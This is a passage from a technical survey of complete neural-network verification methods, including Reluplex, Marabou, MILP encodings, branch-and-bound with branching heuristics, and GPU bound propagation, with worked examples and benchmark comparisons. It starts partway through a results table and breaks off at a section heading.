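| | 4 | timeout | – |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 35 | sat | 23 h |
| | 1 | unsat | 8 min |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | unsat | 7.8 h |
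| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | unsat | 3.5 h |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | unsat | 5.4 h |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | unsat | 50 h |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | sat | 11 h |
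| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | unsat | 28 h |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | unsat | 5.5 h |

Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 queries. Property 4 took about five minutes per network on average, while the single query for property 6 took more than two days. The size of the input region probably explains much of this difference. Property 4 covers a 300-foot range of distances, while property 6 covers 50,000 feet and almost every speed. Property 6 also needed about 548,000 splits, compared with about 24,000 for all 42 queries of property 4.

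Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple satisfiable queries, using two of the networks and a four-hour limit. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, with the ReLUs encoded as integer constraints, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the rest. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them.

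The comparison shows that general solvers perform badly on a plain encoding, but it exaggerates the benefit of the Reluplex search itself. The SMT solvers used exact arithmetic, which is usually at least ten times slower than Reluplex's floating-point arithmetic. Gurobi also ran without the linear relaxation that made it competitive in Ehlers's tests, although those tests used a different network.

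### Marabou

Reluplex was a proof of concept. In 2019, Katz and a larger group released Marabou, which they wrote from scratch around the same procedure, with its own simplex engine. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe in *Marabou 2.0* how much the tool's design has changed since then.

Marabou 2.0 makes splitting faster by changing only variable bounds. Adding an equation such as f = b for an active ReLU would force the solver to recompute the tableau. Marabou 2.0 instead introduces an extra variable a = f − b at the start, with a ≥ 0. It can then make the ReLU active by setting the upper bound of a to zero, or inactive by setting the upper bound of f to zero. The equations stay the same throughout the search, and the solver only has to restore the old bounds to undo a split. This change cut the running time of the simplex engine by more than half.

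A second change is that Marabou 2.0 uses the network's layers to compute bounds, whereas simplex works on a flat list of equations. Marabou 2.0 reconstructs the layers and, by default, runs a form of bound propagation that keeps linear formulas as well as numerical limits for each neuron. It repeats this analysis at every new state of the search, so each split can fix more neurons before simplex starts.

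Marabou originally handled only ReLU and maximum functions. Version 2.0 supports more than ten kinds of nonlinear constraint, and users can combine these with their own linear constraints, so a query can cover more than a single run of a network. Amir and colleagues, for instance, looked for infinite loops in a robot's behaviour by linking several copies of its controller, one for each time step, and requiring the last state to equal the first. Marabou found loops that gradient-based searches had missed, and the researchers later observed such loops on a real robot. Marabou can also run in parallel and produce proofs that a separate program checks, which later sections cover.

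### Searching by total error

The most fundamental change replaced the Reluplex repairs themselves. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, point out that a Reluplex repair can violate the linear constraints, and that only a split can stop the resulting cycles. Their method, DeepSoI, stays inside the relaxation and reduces the combined error of all the ReLUs. For one ReLU the error is

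E = min(f − b, f).

The first term is zero if the ReLU's input and output match the active case, and the second is zero if they match the inactive case. Neither term can be negative inside the triangle relaxation. The errors therefore sum to zero only at a point where every ReLU is correct, and such a point is a real counterexample.

The "min" makes this sum hard to minimise directly, but once the solver picks one of the two terms for each ReLU, the sum becomes linear and a linear-programming solver can minimise it. DeepSoI picks a set of terms, finds the minimum, then switches the term of one random ReLU and finds the new minimum. It always keeps a switch that lowers the minimum. If a switch raises the minimum by Δ, DeepSoI keeps it with probability exp(−βΔ), where β is a constant, so the search can escape local minima.

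In the small network, the spurious counterexample at (1, 0) has b1 = b2 = 1 and f1 = f2 = 1.5, so the total error is 1. If the "active" term is used for both ReLUs, the sum is (f1 − b1) + (f2 − b2) = y − 2x1. For the satisfiable query y ≥ 1.6, solving one linear program reduces this sum to zero, for example at x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0. For the unsatisfiable query y ≥ 2.5, the sum is at least 0.5, and no other choice of terms reaches zero.

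To prove a query unsatisfiable with this search alone, DeepSoI would have to try every combination of terms, which is impractical for a large network. Marabou therefore runs DeepSoI for a short time at each state of an ordinary splitting search. Marabou uses the failed attempts to find which ReLUs change the total error most, and splits on those first.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 990 queries about image networks with 512 to 5,196 ReLUs, with a one-hour limit per query. Marabou solved 463 using only the relaxation and splitting. Adding DeepSoI with the same splitting rule raised this to 711, and the new splitting rule raised it to 730. ERAN, another complete verifier that runs on CPUs, solved 663. ERAN did better under time limits below about 30 seconds, probably because DeepSoI spends longer on each state. In a later comparison with both tools using two threads, Marabou's clearest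 advantage was on sat queries, which fits DeepSoI's design, as it steers the search towards counterexamples.

### Simplex-based solving today

In 2024, Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries. Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB. At VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou came second overall and first among verifiers that ran without a GPU.

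Results on the ACAS Xu networks show how much the wider field has improved since 2017. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 186 queries, which check the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. The competition allowed 116 seconds per query, and three verifiers, nnenum, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, solved all 186.

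Faster hardware accounts for part of this. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN ran on machines with a GPU, and nnenum had 64 virtual processors. But the methods have changed too, and none of the three tools uses the Reluplex procedure. α,β-CROWN relies mainly on bound propagation, and nnenum on computing sets of outputs. NeuralSAT is the closest to Reluplex, since it keeps the DPLL(T) framework and learns clauses from conflicts. All three still use linear programming as a supporting tool, at least for some queries.

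Marabou was not among the seven tools in the 2025 results, but its development continues. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added a procedure that tries several splits, two levels deep, before choosing one. If a neuron is active in both branches of a trial split, it must be active in general, so Marabou can fix it as active without splitting on it. In tests on Marabou and α,β-CROWN, the tools solved up to 57% more queries with lookahead.

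## Mixed-integer linear encodings

A verifier can encode the whole query as a mixed-integer linear program and pass it to a general optimiser such as Gurobi or CPLEX, so it does not need its own search procedure. A binary variable for each ReLU indicates which of its two linear pieces applies.

### The big-M encoding

Take an unstable neuron with input z, output a and guaranteed limits l < 0 < u on z. The encoding adds a binary variable d, which is 1 when the ReLU is active, and four inequalities:

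a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ ud, a ≤ z − l(1 − d).

If d = 1, the last inequality becomes a ≤ z. Together with a ≥ z, this gives a = z, so a ≥ 0 requires z ≥ 0. The inequality a ≤ ud becomes a ≤ u, which excludes nothing. If d = 0, a ≤ ud and a ≥ 0 give a = 0, so a ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. The last inequality becomes a ≤ z − l, which always holds because z is never below l. A constant large enough to switch a constraint off is usually called a "big-M" constant, and here those constants are u and −l.

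The optimiser first lets d take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. For a given z, the upper bound ud on a rises with d while the other upper bound, z − l(1 − d), falls, so a can be largest where the two are equal, at d = (z − l)/(u − l). Its value there is u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that the relaxed encoding is therefore the same as Ehlers's.

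On the small network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with inputs in [−1, 1], the first linear program gives y ≤ 3, with d1 = d2 = 0.75 at the point (1, 0). These values are fractional, so the optimiser branches by fixing one variable at a time:

| Fixed variables | Upper limit on y |
|---|---|
| none | 3 |
| d1 = 0 | 2 |
| d1 = 1 | 3 |
| d1 = 1, d2 = 0 | 2 |
| d1 = 1, d2 = 1 | 2 |

This proves y ≤ 2.5. The proof takes five linear programs, one more than solving all four activation patterns separately, so branching saves work only when a single bound rules out many patterns. Here, only the bound for d1 = 0 settled more than one pattern, and it settled two.

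A MILP can optimise a quantity as well as decide a query. Researchers have used this to find the smallest input change that alters a classification.

### Max-pooling and misclassification

A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of several values, m = max(v₁, …, vₖ). Tjeng and colleagues give each input a binary variable dᵢ, require the dᵢ to sum to 1, and add

m ≥ vᵢ, m ≤ vᵢ + (1 − dᵢ)(Uᵢ − lᵢ),

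where lᵢ is the lower limit of vᵢ and Uᵢ is the largest upper limit among the other inputs. If dᵢ = 1, then m = vᵢ. If dᵢ = 0, the right-hand side is at least Uᵢ, so it doesn't restrict m. An input whose upper limit lies below another input's lower limit can never be the maximum, and the encoding leaves it out. Average pooling needs no binary variables because it is linear.

The same construction expresses misclassification. A counterexample is an allowed input with m ≥ y_c, where m is the highest score among the rival classes and y_c is the score of the correct class. On one digit classifier, Tjeng and colleagues could eliminate an average of 6.6 of the ten digits before the main search began.

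Many classifiers end with a softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities and so has no exact linear encoding. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) avoids encoding the softmax when the property only compares class probabilities. Class i is at least α times as probable as class j exactly when its score is higher by at least ln α, which is a linear condition.

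### Why the limits decide the solving time

Any valid bounds l and u make the encoding exact, but loose bounds weaken its relaxation. With l = −10 and u = 10 for both neurons of the small network, the first linear program gives y ≤ 11 instead of y ≤ 3. Tight bounds can also show that a neuron is stable, in which case it needs no binary variable.

Suppose the small network had another neuron in a second layer, with input z3 = a1 + a2 − c. The table shows the upper bound on z3 from three methods, ordered from fastest to slowest. A dash means that a faster method already proved the neuron inactive.

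| c | Intervals | Linear program | MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | −0.5 | – | – |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | – |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Tjeng and colleagues call their version of this procedure progressive bounds tightening. They compute interval bounds first and solve linear programs only for neurons that still look unstable. Once a neuron is provably inactive, they stop, because tightening its upper bound further would not improve the encoding. In the first layer they use only interval bounds, which are exact there because the inputs vary independently.

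A bounding MILP includes the binary variables of earlier layers, so it can be hard to solve. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, set up two per neuron, one for the largest positive part of its input and one for the largest negative part. They gave each MILP five minutes and used the solver's best proven bound if it had not finished. Computing these bounds is worthwhile when many queries concern the same network, because the bounds can be reused. Neurons in the same layer can also be bounded in parallel.

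### The first MILP verifiers

Several groups developed such encodings independently in 2017. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, used a single large constant M for all neurons. They checked a controller with three hidden layers of 16 ReLUs that balances a pole on a moving cart. Gurobi took less than a second to find a state near the left end of the track in which the controller pushed the cart the wrong way. Their largest problem had 526 binary variables and took 40 seconds, although they had fixed all but 50 of that network's 1,000 inputs. They also added small slack terms to the equations because rounding in the optimiser could otherwise make a reachable output look unreachable.

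Cheng and colleagues gave each neuron its own constant. They compared a uniform M of 10,000, constants from interval arithmetic, and constants from small MILPs that cover only the preceding layers. With the small MILPs, they also set the optimiser to branch on early layers first. For one unsat query on a digit classifier with 100 hidden neurons, the times were 478, 187 and 35 seconds. For another, intervals took longer than the uniform constant (764 seconds against 517), and the small MILPs took 41 seconds. However, the extra preparation raised the time for an easy sat query from under a second to 328 seconds. On a network with 200 hidden neurons, several queries that had timed out after an hour finished in one or two minutes.

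Fischetti and Jo tested their tightened limits on five digit classifiers with 24 to 70 hidden neurons. They gave CPLEX five minutes to find the smallest change that would make the classifier mistake one digit for a specified other digit. Tightening raised the share of problems solved from 24% to 98% on a 54-neuron network, and from 7% to 67% on the 70-neuron network. These figures exclude tightening time. Networks with fewer than 200 hidden neurons could still take an hour or more.

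Tjeng and colleagues used essentially the same encoding on far larger networks. They tested which parts of their method mattered by removing one at a time, using a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and a robustness radius of 0.1:

| Version | Computing limits | Main search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s |
| Linear programs without intervals first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s |
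| Limits valid for every possible image | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s |
| One constant M = max(−l, u) in place of l and u | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s |

The time in the third row excludes about an hour of reusable preparation. Its bounds, like Fischetti and Jo's, cover the whole input space. A robustness query allows only small changes to one image, so bounds computed for that region are much tighter. In the last row, most of the extra time goes into computing bounds, probably because a looser encoding of one layer also makes the linear programs for later layers harder and less precise. With the full method, at least half the queries needed no branching.

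The number of unstable neurons explains much of the remaining variation, as it did for other verifiers. These are averages for five digit classifiers at radius 0.1:

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional | for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
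| Two hidden layers | on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer | for provable robustness | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The shortest and longest times both come from networks trained for provable robustness, but the slowest network was trained with a different kind of relaxation from the one used for the two convolutional networks. Its training left more than half of its neurons unstable.

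The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tried was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 units, several orders of magnitude more than any complete verifier had handled before. Their solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of test images. However, the network misclassified 72.93% of the images before any change, and each of those is already a counterexample. The unsolved cases make up about 1.1% of the images it classified correctly.

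Tjeng and colleagues also found the smallest adversarial changes 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They took the Reluplex times from another paper, so hardware differences may explain some of the gap. Even so, a general optimiser with good bounds had clearly become competitive.

### A stronger encoding of each neuron

The triangle relaxation uses only the limits on z and ignores the limits on the inputs that z sums. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, show that this makes the big-M relaxation looser than it needs to be. For example, if z = x1 + x2 − 1.5 with both inputs in [0, 1], the true output at (1, 0) is 0, but the big-M relaxation allows 0.25. The inequality a ≤ 0.5·x2 rules out that value, and the true output satisfies it for all inputs in [0, 1].

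Their encoding contains every inequality of this type. For a neuron with weights wᵢ and bias b, let pᵢ be the value of input i that makes wᵢxᵢ smallest and qᵢ the value that makes it largest. Each subset I of the inputs then gives one inequality:

a ≤ Σ_{i in I} wᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ(1 − d)) + (b + Σ_{i not in I} wᵢqᵢ)d.

If I is empty, the constraint becomes a ≤ ud, and if I contains every input, it becomes a ≤ z − l(1 − d), where l and u are the bounds from interval arithmetic. The big-M encoding therefore uses only two of the possible choices of I. With all of them, the encoding is "ideal", meaning that d is an integer at every corner of the relaxation.

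In the small network, the subset containing only x2 gives a1 ≤ 1 + x2 for one neuron and a2 ≤ 1 − x2 for the other. Adding the two inequalities gives y ≤ 2, the true maximum, without branching.

A neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ such inequalities, more than a million for 20 inputs, so an optimiser can't include them all from the start. Anderson and colleagues start with big-M and add others as needed. At the current solution of the linear program, each input contributes either wᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ(1 − d)) or wᵢqᵢd to the right-hand side. The choices are independent, so taking the smaller term for each input gives the tightest limit, in time proportional to n. If the value of a exceeds that limit, the optimiser adds the inequality and solves the linear program again.

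For example, the first solution for the small network has x1 = 1, x2 = 0, d1 = 0.75 and a1 = 1.5. The two possible terms are 1.25 and 0.75 for x1, and 0.25 and 0.75 for x2. Choosing the smaller term for each input gives the inequality a1 ≤ 1 + x2. Its right-hand side is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, so a1 = 1.5 violates it.

An inequality added in this way is called a cutting plane. Later verifiers used cutting planes in bound computations on GPUs. Another ideal encoding avoids the exponentially long list by giving each neuron its own copy of its inputs, but the number of variables then grows with the product of neighbouring layers' sizes.

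Anderson and colleagues compared these options on 100 robustness queries for each of two digit classifiers, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per query. Both networks have 692 ReLUs. They trained one normally and the other with a penalty on large weights, which raised the average share of stable ReLUs from 27.8% to 73.1%. The times are a type of geometric mean, which limits the influence of extreme values:

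| Encoding | Normal training | Weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| big-M, no cutting planes | 1,800 s | 1,646 s |
| big-M, Gurobi's own cutting planes | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| copied inputs | 890 s | 1,120 s |
| big-M plus the new inequalities | 174 s | 9 s |

The new inequalities helped, but each one enlarges the linear programs that follow. The inequalities are also ideal only for one neuron at a time, so the optimiser may still have to branch.

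*Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) divides a neuron's inputs into N groups and treats each group's weighted sum as a single input. The encoding is as strong as big-M with one group and as strong as Anderson and colleagues' encoding with one group per input. Intermediate values of N offer a compromise that needs only N extra variables per neuron. Tsay and colleagues recommend grouping inputs with similar weights, since one large weight makes the group's limits almost useless for inputs with smaller weights. Their encodings solved 25% more problems than big-M within an hour and were 2.2 times as fast on average on the problems solved.

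### Where verifiers use MILP in 2026

Large networks are difficult to verify with MILP because of the number of binary variables. In experiments on digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) found in *E-Globe* that MILP solving time grew exponentially with that number. They instead write z as p − q, where p and q are nonnegative and at least one is zero. Fischetti and Jo used the same decomposition but enforced it with a binary variable. Without that variable, a nonlinear solver can find counterexamples quickly, but it may stop at a local optimum, so *E-Globe* relies on bound propagation for proofs.

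MILP remains useful when few binary variables are left. According to the tool descriptions collected by Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses it for smaller networks, after computing tight bounds for every layer with its own bound propagation. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, searches mainly on a GPU but can pass selected subproblems to a MILP solver. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, also includes MILP solving. The descriptions list a Gurobi licence as a requirement for all three, although α,β-CROWN needs it only for certain benchmarks.

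## Branch-and-bound over inputs and activations

A MILP solver already works by branch-and-bound, but a verifier that runs this search itself can choose splits and bounds that suit neural networks.

### The algorithm

To check the property y ≤ c, the search works on a list of cases. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines each case as a subset of the allowed inputs together with a set of ReLUs whose states are fixed. The first case contains every allowed input and fixes no ReLU.

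```
cases ← { (all allowed inputs, no ReLU fixed) }
while cases is not empty:
    remove a case C from cases           # choice: which case next
    B ← upper bound on y over C          # choice: how to bound
    if B ≤ c: continue                   # C is closed
    x ← an input in C suggested by the bound
    if f(x) > c: return sat, x
    split C into C1 and C2               # choice: what to split
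    add C1 and C2 to cases
return unsat
```

If the verifier computes bounds with linear programming, x is the input at which the linear program reaches its maximum. If the linear program has no solution, the case contains no inputs, so the verifier closes it.

On the small network with c = 2.5, the triangle relaxation gives the same bounds as the MILP search in the previous section. The bound is 3 at first, 2 after the split z1 ≤ 0, and still 3 after z1 ≥ 0. It stays at 3 because at the input (1, 1), where z2 = 0, the relaxation allows the second ReLU to output 1 instead of 0. Splitting on that ReLU gives a bound of 2 in both branches. The bound is then below 2.5 in all three remaining cases, which proves the property.

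For ReLU networks, a search that splits on activations always terminates. Each split fixes one more ReLU, so a branch can continue only until every ReLU is fixed. At that point the linear program is exact, so either its maximum is at most c and the property holds in that case, or its solution is a real counterexample.

### Earlier verifiers as special cases

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that Reluplex and Planet are both forms of branch-and-bound. Their longer follow-up, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, added two more verifiers, ReluVal and Neurify:

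| Verifier | What it splits | How it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | ReLUs that it has repaired too often | linear constraints, with a ≤ u as the only upper limit on an unstable ReLU |
| Planet | ReLUs, with no rule for choosing | triangle relaxation |
| ReluVal | input ranges, chosen by gradients | interval bounds that keep linear formulas in the inputs |
| Neurify | ReLUs, chosen by gradients | linear programming |

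None of the four gives priority to particular cases. Reluplex's repairs correspond to the step that looks for a counterexample.

The framework made it easy to recombine the parts. Bunel and colleagues built a verifier called BaBSB, which halves one input range at a time and recomputes every neuron's bounds after each split. It chooses which input to split by quickly estimating the bounds that each split would give. On 188 ACAS Xu queries, they report that BaBSB solved 98.4% within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3% within two hours. BaBSB reached Reluplex's success rate about 100 times faster. Part of this gap may come from software, because Reluplex and Planet used the linear-programming library GLPK, while the new methods used the potentially faster Gurobi.

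BaBSB took an average of 1.81 seconds per case, compared with 0.0015 seconds for Planet, but its tighter bounds let it close cases much earlier. A version that always halved the longest input range examined about ten times as many cases as BaBSB.

On larger networks, bounds that are slow to compute take more time than they save. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* also tested digit classifiers with 1,226 and 4,804 ReLUs. A single linear program took 0.17 seconds on the smaller network and more than two seconds on the larger one. A ReLU-splitting method that recomputed all bounds by linear programming solved none of the easy queries within 100 seconds. The most successful method, BaBSR, used rough bounds for the hidden neurons and solved only one linear program per case. The paper suggested using GPUs to compute tighter bounds quickly, and later verifiers did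 so.

### Splitting inputs or ReLUs

Halving an input range tightens the bounds on neurons in every layer, and neither half is ever empty. Fixing a ReLU in a late layer often barely tightens the bounds in earlier layers. Input splitting is therefore a natural choice for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, and ReluVal splits only on inputs.

In the small network, suppose the verifier splits x1 at 0. The half with x1 ≤ 0 has a bound of 4/3 and closes. The other half has a bound of 8/3, which is above 2.5, so the verifier splits it again at x1 = 0.5. This gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, so both parts close. The proof needs three cases, as it did with ReLU splitting. Splitting x2 first would be worse, because both halves would have a bound of 8/3.

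Input splitting can fail to terminate, however, if the property holds with no slack, as y ≤ 2 does. No matter how many times the verifier halves the ranges, one box still has (1, 1) as a corner. In that box z2 can be positive or negative, so the triangle relaxation gives a bound slightly above 2. ReLU splitting proves y ≤ 2 with the same three cases as before.

The number of inputs is a bigger obstacle in practice. Halving every pixel range of a 784-pixel image once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) therefore uses only ReLU splits, which earlier work had found far more efficient for high-dimensional inputs.

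### Scoring the possible splits

A large network may have thousands of unstable neurons, and choosing a poor one to split near the top of the tree duplicates work in every branch below it. BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound.

Suppose a neuron's output enters the upper bound on y with a positive coefficient λ. The relaxation replaces the ReLU with the upper edge of its triangle, sz + t, where s = u/(u − l) and t = −ul/(u − l). Let b be the neuron's bias, which is part of z. Fixing the ReLU as inactive removes the edge, and fixing it as active replaces sz + t with z. If everything else stays the same, the bound falls by

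λ(sb + t) in the inactive case and λ((s − 1)b + t) in the active case.

BaBSR scores the neuron by the absolute value of the smaller of the two numbers, because a proof has to close both cases. In the small network, both ReLUs have λ = 1, b = 0 and t = 1, so each scores 1. One backward pass through the network gives the scores for all neurons.

The assumption that everything else stays the same can be badly wrong. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* includes small synthetic networks in which neurons in the same layer are strongly correlated. Fixing one neuron therefore changes the bounds of many others. BaBSR did poorly on these networks, and a MILP solver did best. BaBSR also no longer outperformed MILP on the hardest queries for the 1,226-ReLU classifier, possibly because the estimates become less reliable after many splits.

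Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses BaBSR's estimated scores to shortlist splits, then computes the bounds that result from each one and keeps the best split. FSB is the standard branching rule in α,β-CROWN.

Davis and colleagues treat FSB as lookahead of depth one and use depth two in their own method. Because this takes more time, they use it only at the top of the tree and then return to a faster rule. Their Marabou version scores a split by how many other neurons it stabilises. If it stabilises p neurons in one branch and q in the other, the score is pq/(p + q + 1), which favours balanced splits. For example, a split that stabilises five neurons in each branch scores 2.3, while one that stabilises nine in one branch and one in the other scores 0.8.

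The headline gain of 57% comes from one benchmark, where Marabou with BaBSR went from solving 30 of 235 queries to solving 47. On most of the digit classifiers, the number of solved queries changed by only a few. α,β-CROWN went from 617 to 619 solved queries across six benchmarks, but its average time on unsat queries that needed branching fell by 15% to 24%. Lookahead can slow down easy queries. One went from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, while a harder query fell from 538 to 66 seconds.

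A verifier can also learn a branching rule from earlier searches, for instance with reinforcement learning or a graph neural network. This makes most sense when many queries concern the same network. Davis and colleagues note that graph-network rules need training in advance and usually depend on the kind of queries in the training data.

### Using the spurious counterexample

BaBSR scores a neuron over its whole input range, but the bound may fail because of an error at one input. Li and colleagues give an example of two neurons with equal influence on the output. The first neuron's input ranges from −2 to 18 and the second's from −4 to 4, so the first looks more uncertain. At the spurious counterexample, however, their inputs are 8 and 0, and the relaxation overestimates their outputs by 1 and 2, respectively. Splitting on the second neuron therefore removes the larger error.

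The DRG-BaB method multiplies this error by the neuron's coefficient in the bound and splits on the neuron with the highest product. Finding the spurious counterexample takes almost no extra computation, because bound propagation has already produced a linear formula in the inputs, which reaches its extreme value at a corner of the input box. The score excludes errors from the lower edge of the relaxation because α,β-CROWN can adjust that edge without splitting.

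Li and colleagues built the method into α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR and FSB. The table gives the mean number of branches, with the mean time in brackets:

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
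| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

FSB needed the fewest branches on every network and was the fastest on all but the deep one. A few very hard queries made DRG-BaB's mean high on the wide network, but its median time there was the lowest of the three. The large reduction on the deep network also looks smaller when measured by medians, since BaBSR's median was only one branch.

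The coefficients have to come from the relaxation. When Li and colleagues used gradients of the real network instead, the mean number of branches on the deep network rose from 8 to more than 300,000. One reason is that an inactive ReLU has a gradient of zero, even if its relaxation error prevents the proof.

### Search order and skipped levels

For an unsat query, the verifier has to close every case, so the order in which it takes them doesn't change the size of the tree unless it learns something from earlier cases. For a sat query, it can stop at the first counterexample. BaBSR takes the case with the loosest bound first, according to *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021).

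The tool Oliva concentrates on finding counterexamples. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang et al., 2026) compared it with α,β-CROWN on 500 queries. Oliva found more counterexamples (44 against 7) but proved fewer properties (284 against 364). Exploring subproblems in an order that suits sat queries therefore does not remove the need for good bounds on unsat ones.

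Ren and colleagues' own tool, BMiner, saves time by bounding only some of the cases on a path. Bounds usually improve with each split, so the verifier can fix several ReLUs at once and check whether the resulting case closes. BMiner uses the bounds it has already computed to estimate how many splits a path will need. Suppose the bound exceeds c by 4 at the start and by 2.5 after three splits. At that rate the excess would reach zero after eight splits in total, so BMiner tries eight next. It then searches backwards for the earliest point at which the case closes. The cases that branch off the path remain on the list, so the proof still covers every input.

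BMiner's average time was 17% to 29% below α,β-CROWN's, depending on the network. It was up to 45% faster on individual queries, but up to 17% slower when it estimated too far ahead. Bounds in α,β-CROWN occasionally get worse after a split, which makes BMiner's estimate less accurate. This does not affect soundness, because BMiner closes a case only when the actual bound for that case proves the property.

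### Learning from closed cases

When the verifier closes a case, it has shown that no counterexample has that combination of ReLU states. This alone does not help with the rest of an ordinary search tree, because every other path already differs from the closed one in at least one fixed state. To rule out other paths, the verifier has to find a smaller subset of those states that no counterexample can have.

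*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) describes how Marabou does this with a method called PICID. When linear constraints contradict each other, some weighted sum of them gives an impossible inequality. Only the splits that contribute to this sum caused the contradiction, so PICID leaves the others out of the learned clause. α,β-CROWN turns closed cases into cutting planes instead.

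NeuralSAT keeps the DPLL(T) division of work and builds its search around learned clauses. Suppose it has learned that ReLUs 3 and 7 cannot both be active. If a later search path makes ReLU 3 active, the SAT solver makes ReLU 7 inactive without computing a bound. Learned clauses can therefore fix neurons whose bounds are too loose to fix them.

Davis and Wu also derive such facts before the search begins. Their method tries both states of every unstable ReLU and computes quick bounds for each. If one state is impossible, the other must hold everywhere. If one state forces another ReLU to be active or inactive, the method records the implication. For example, in ReluSplitter's gadget from an earlier section, if *a* is active, *b* must be inactive. A SAT solver combines these facts to close cases without new bounds and to shorten clauses that the verifier learns later.

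Davis and colleagues had used a similar step only in Marabou, because bounds in α,β-CROWN can get looser after a split. But looser bounds are still valid, and Davis and Wu use this kind of reasoning in both verifiers.

| Marabou benchmark | Unsat, before → after | Sat, before → after | Timeouts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 99 → 124 | 24 → 24 | 40 → 15 |
| MNIST | 102 → 137 | 27 → 29 | 122 → 85 |
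| SafeNLP (text classifiers) | 242 → 266 | 596 → 575 | 238 → 235 |

The baseline already used PICID, so these gains are in addition to those from ordinary clause learning. On MNIST, trying out the ReLU states took 19% of the running time. Marabou found fewer counterexamples on SafeNLP, which Davis and Wu attribute to it exploring cases in a different order.

The lemmas raised the number of α,β-CROWN's proofs on four image benchmarks from 405 to 414. The number of counterexamples stayed at 307 because an attack had found all of them before branching began.

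## Fast bounds on GPUs: α,β-CROWN and its relatives

A good branching rule reduces the number of cases, but the verifier still has to bound each one. Early branch-and-bound verifiers solved at least one linear program per case. α,β-CROWN and its relatives use matrix multiplications instead, which a GPU can do for thousands of cases at once.

### Why linear programs became the bottleneck

Linear-programming solvers are hard to parallelise on GPUs, and their tighter bounds aren't always worth the extra time. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared them with CROWN, a bound-propagation method (Huan Zhang and colleagues, 2018). On one CIFAR-10 classifier, CROWN proved robustness for 21.5% of test images and took half a second per image. Linear programming with the same bounds on the hidden neurons also proved 21.5%, but took 941 seconds per image. On a digit classifier, linear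 programming proved 3.5% against CROWN's 1.0%, but took 22 seconds per image instead of 0.1.

Large networks make the problem worse. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) ran CPLEX on image classifiers with 5.4 million to just over 30 million parameters. CPLEX could not solve even the first linear program within 200 seconds, so branching never began.

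### The CROWN bound

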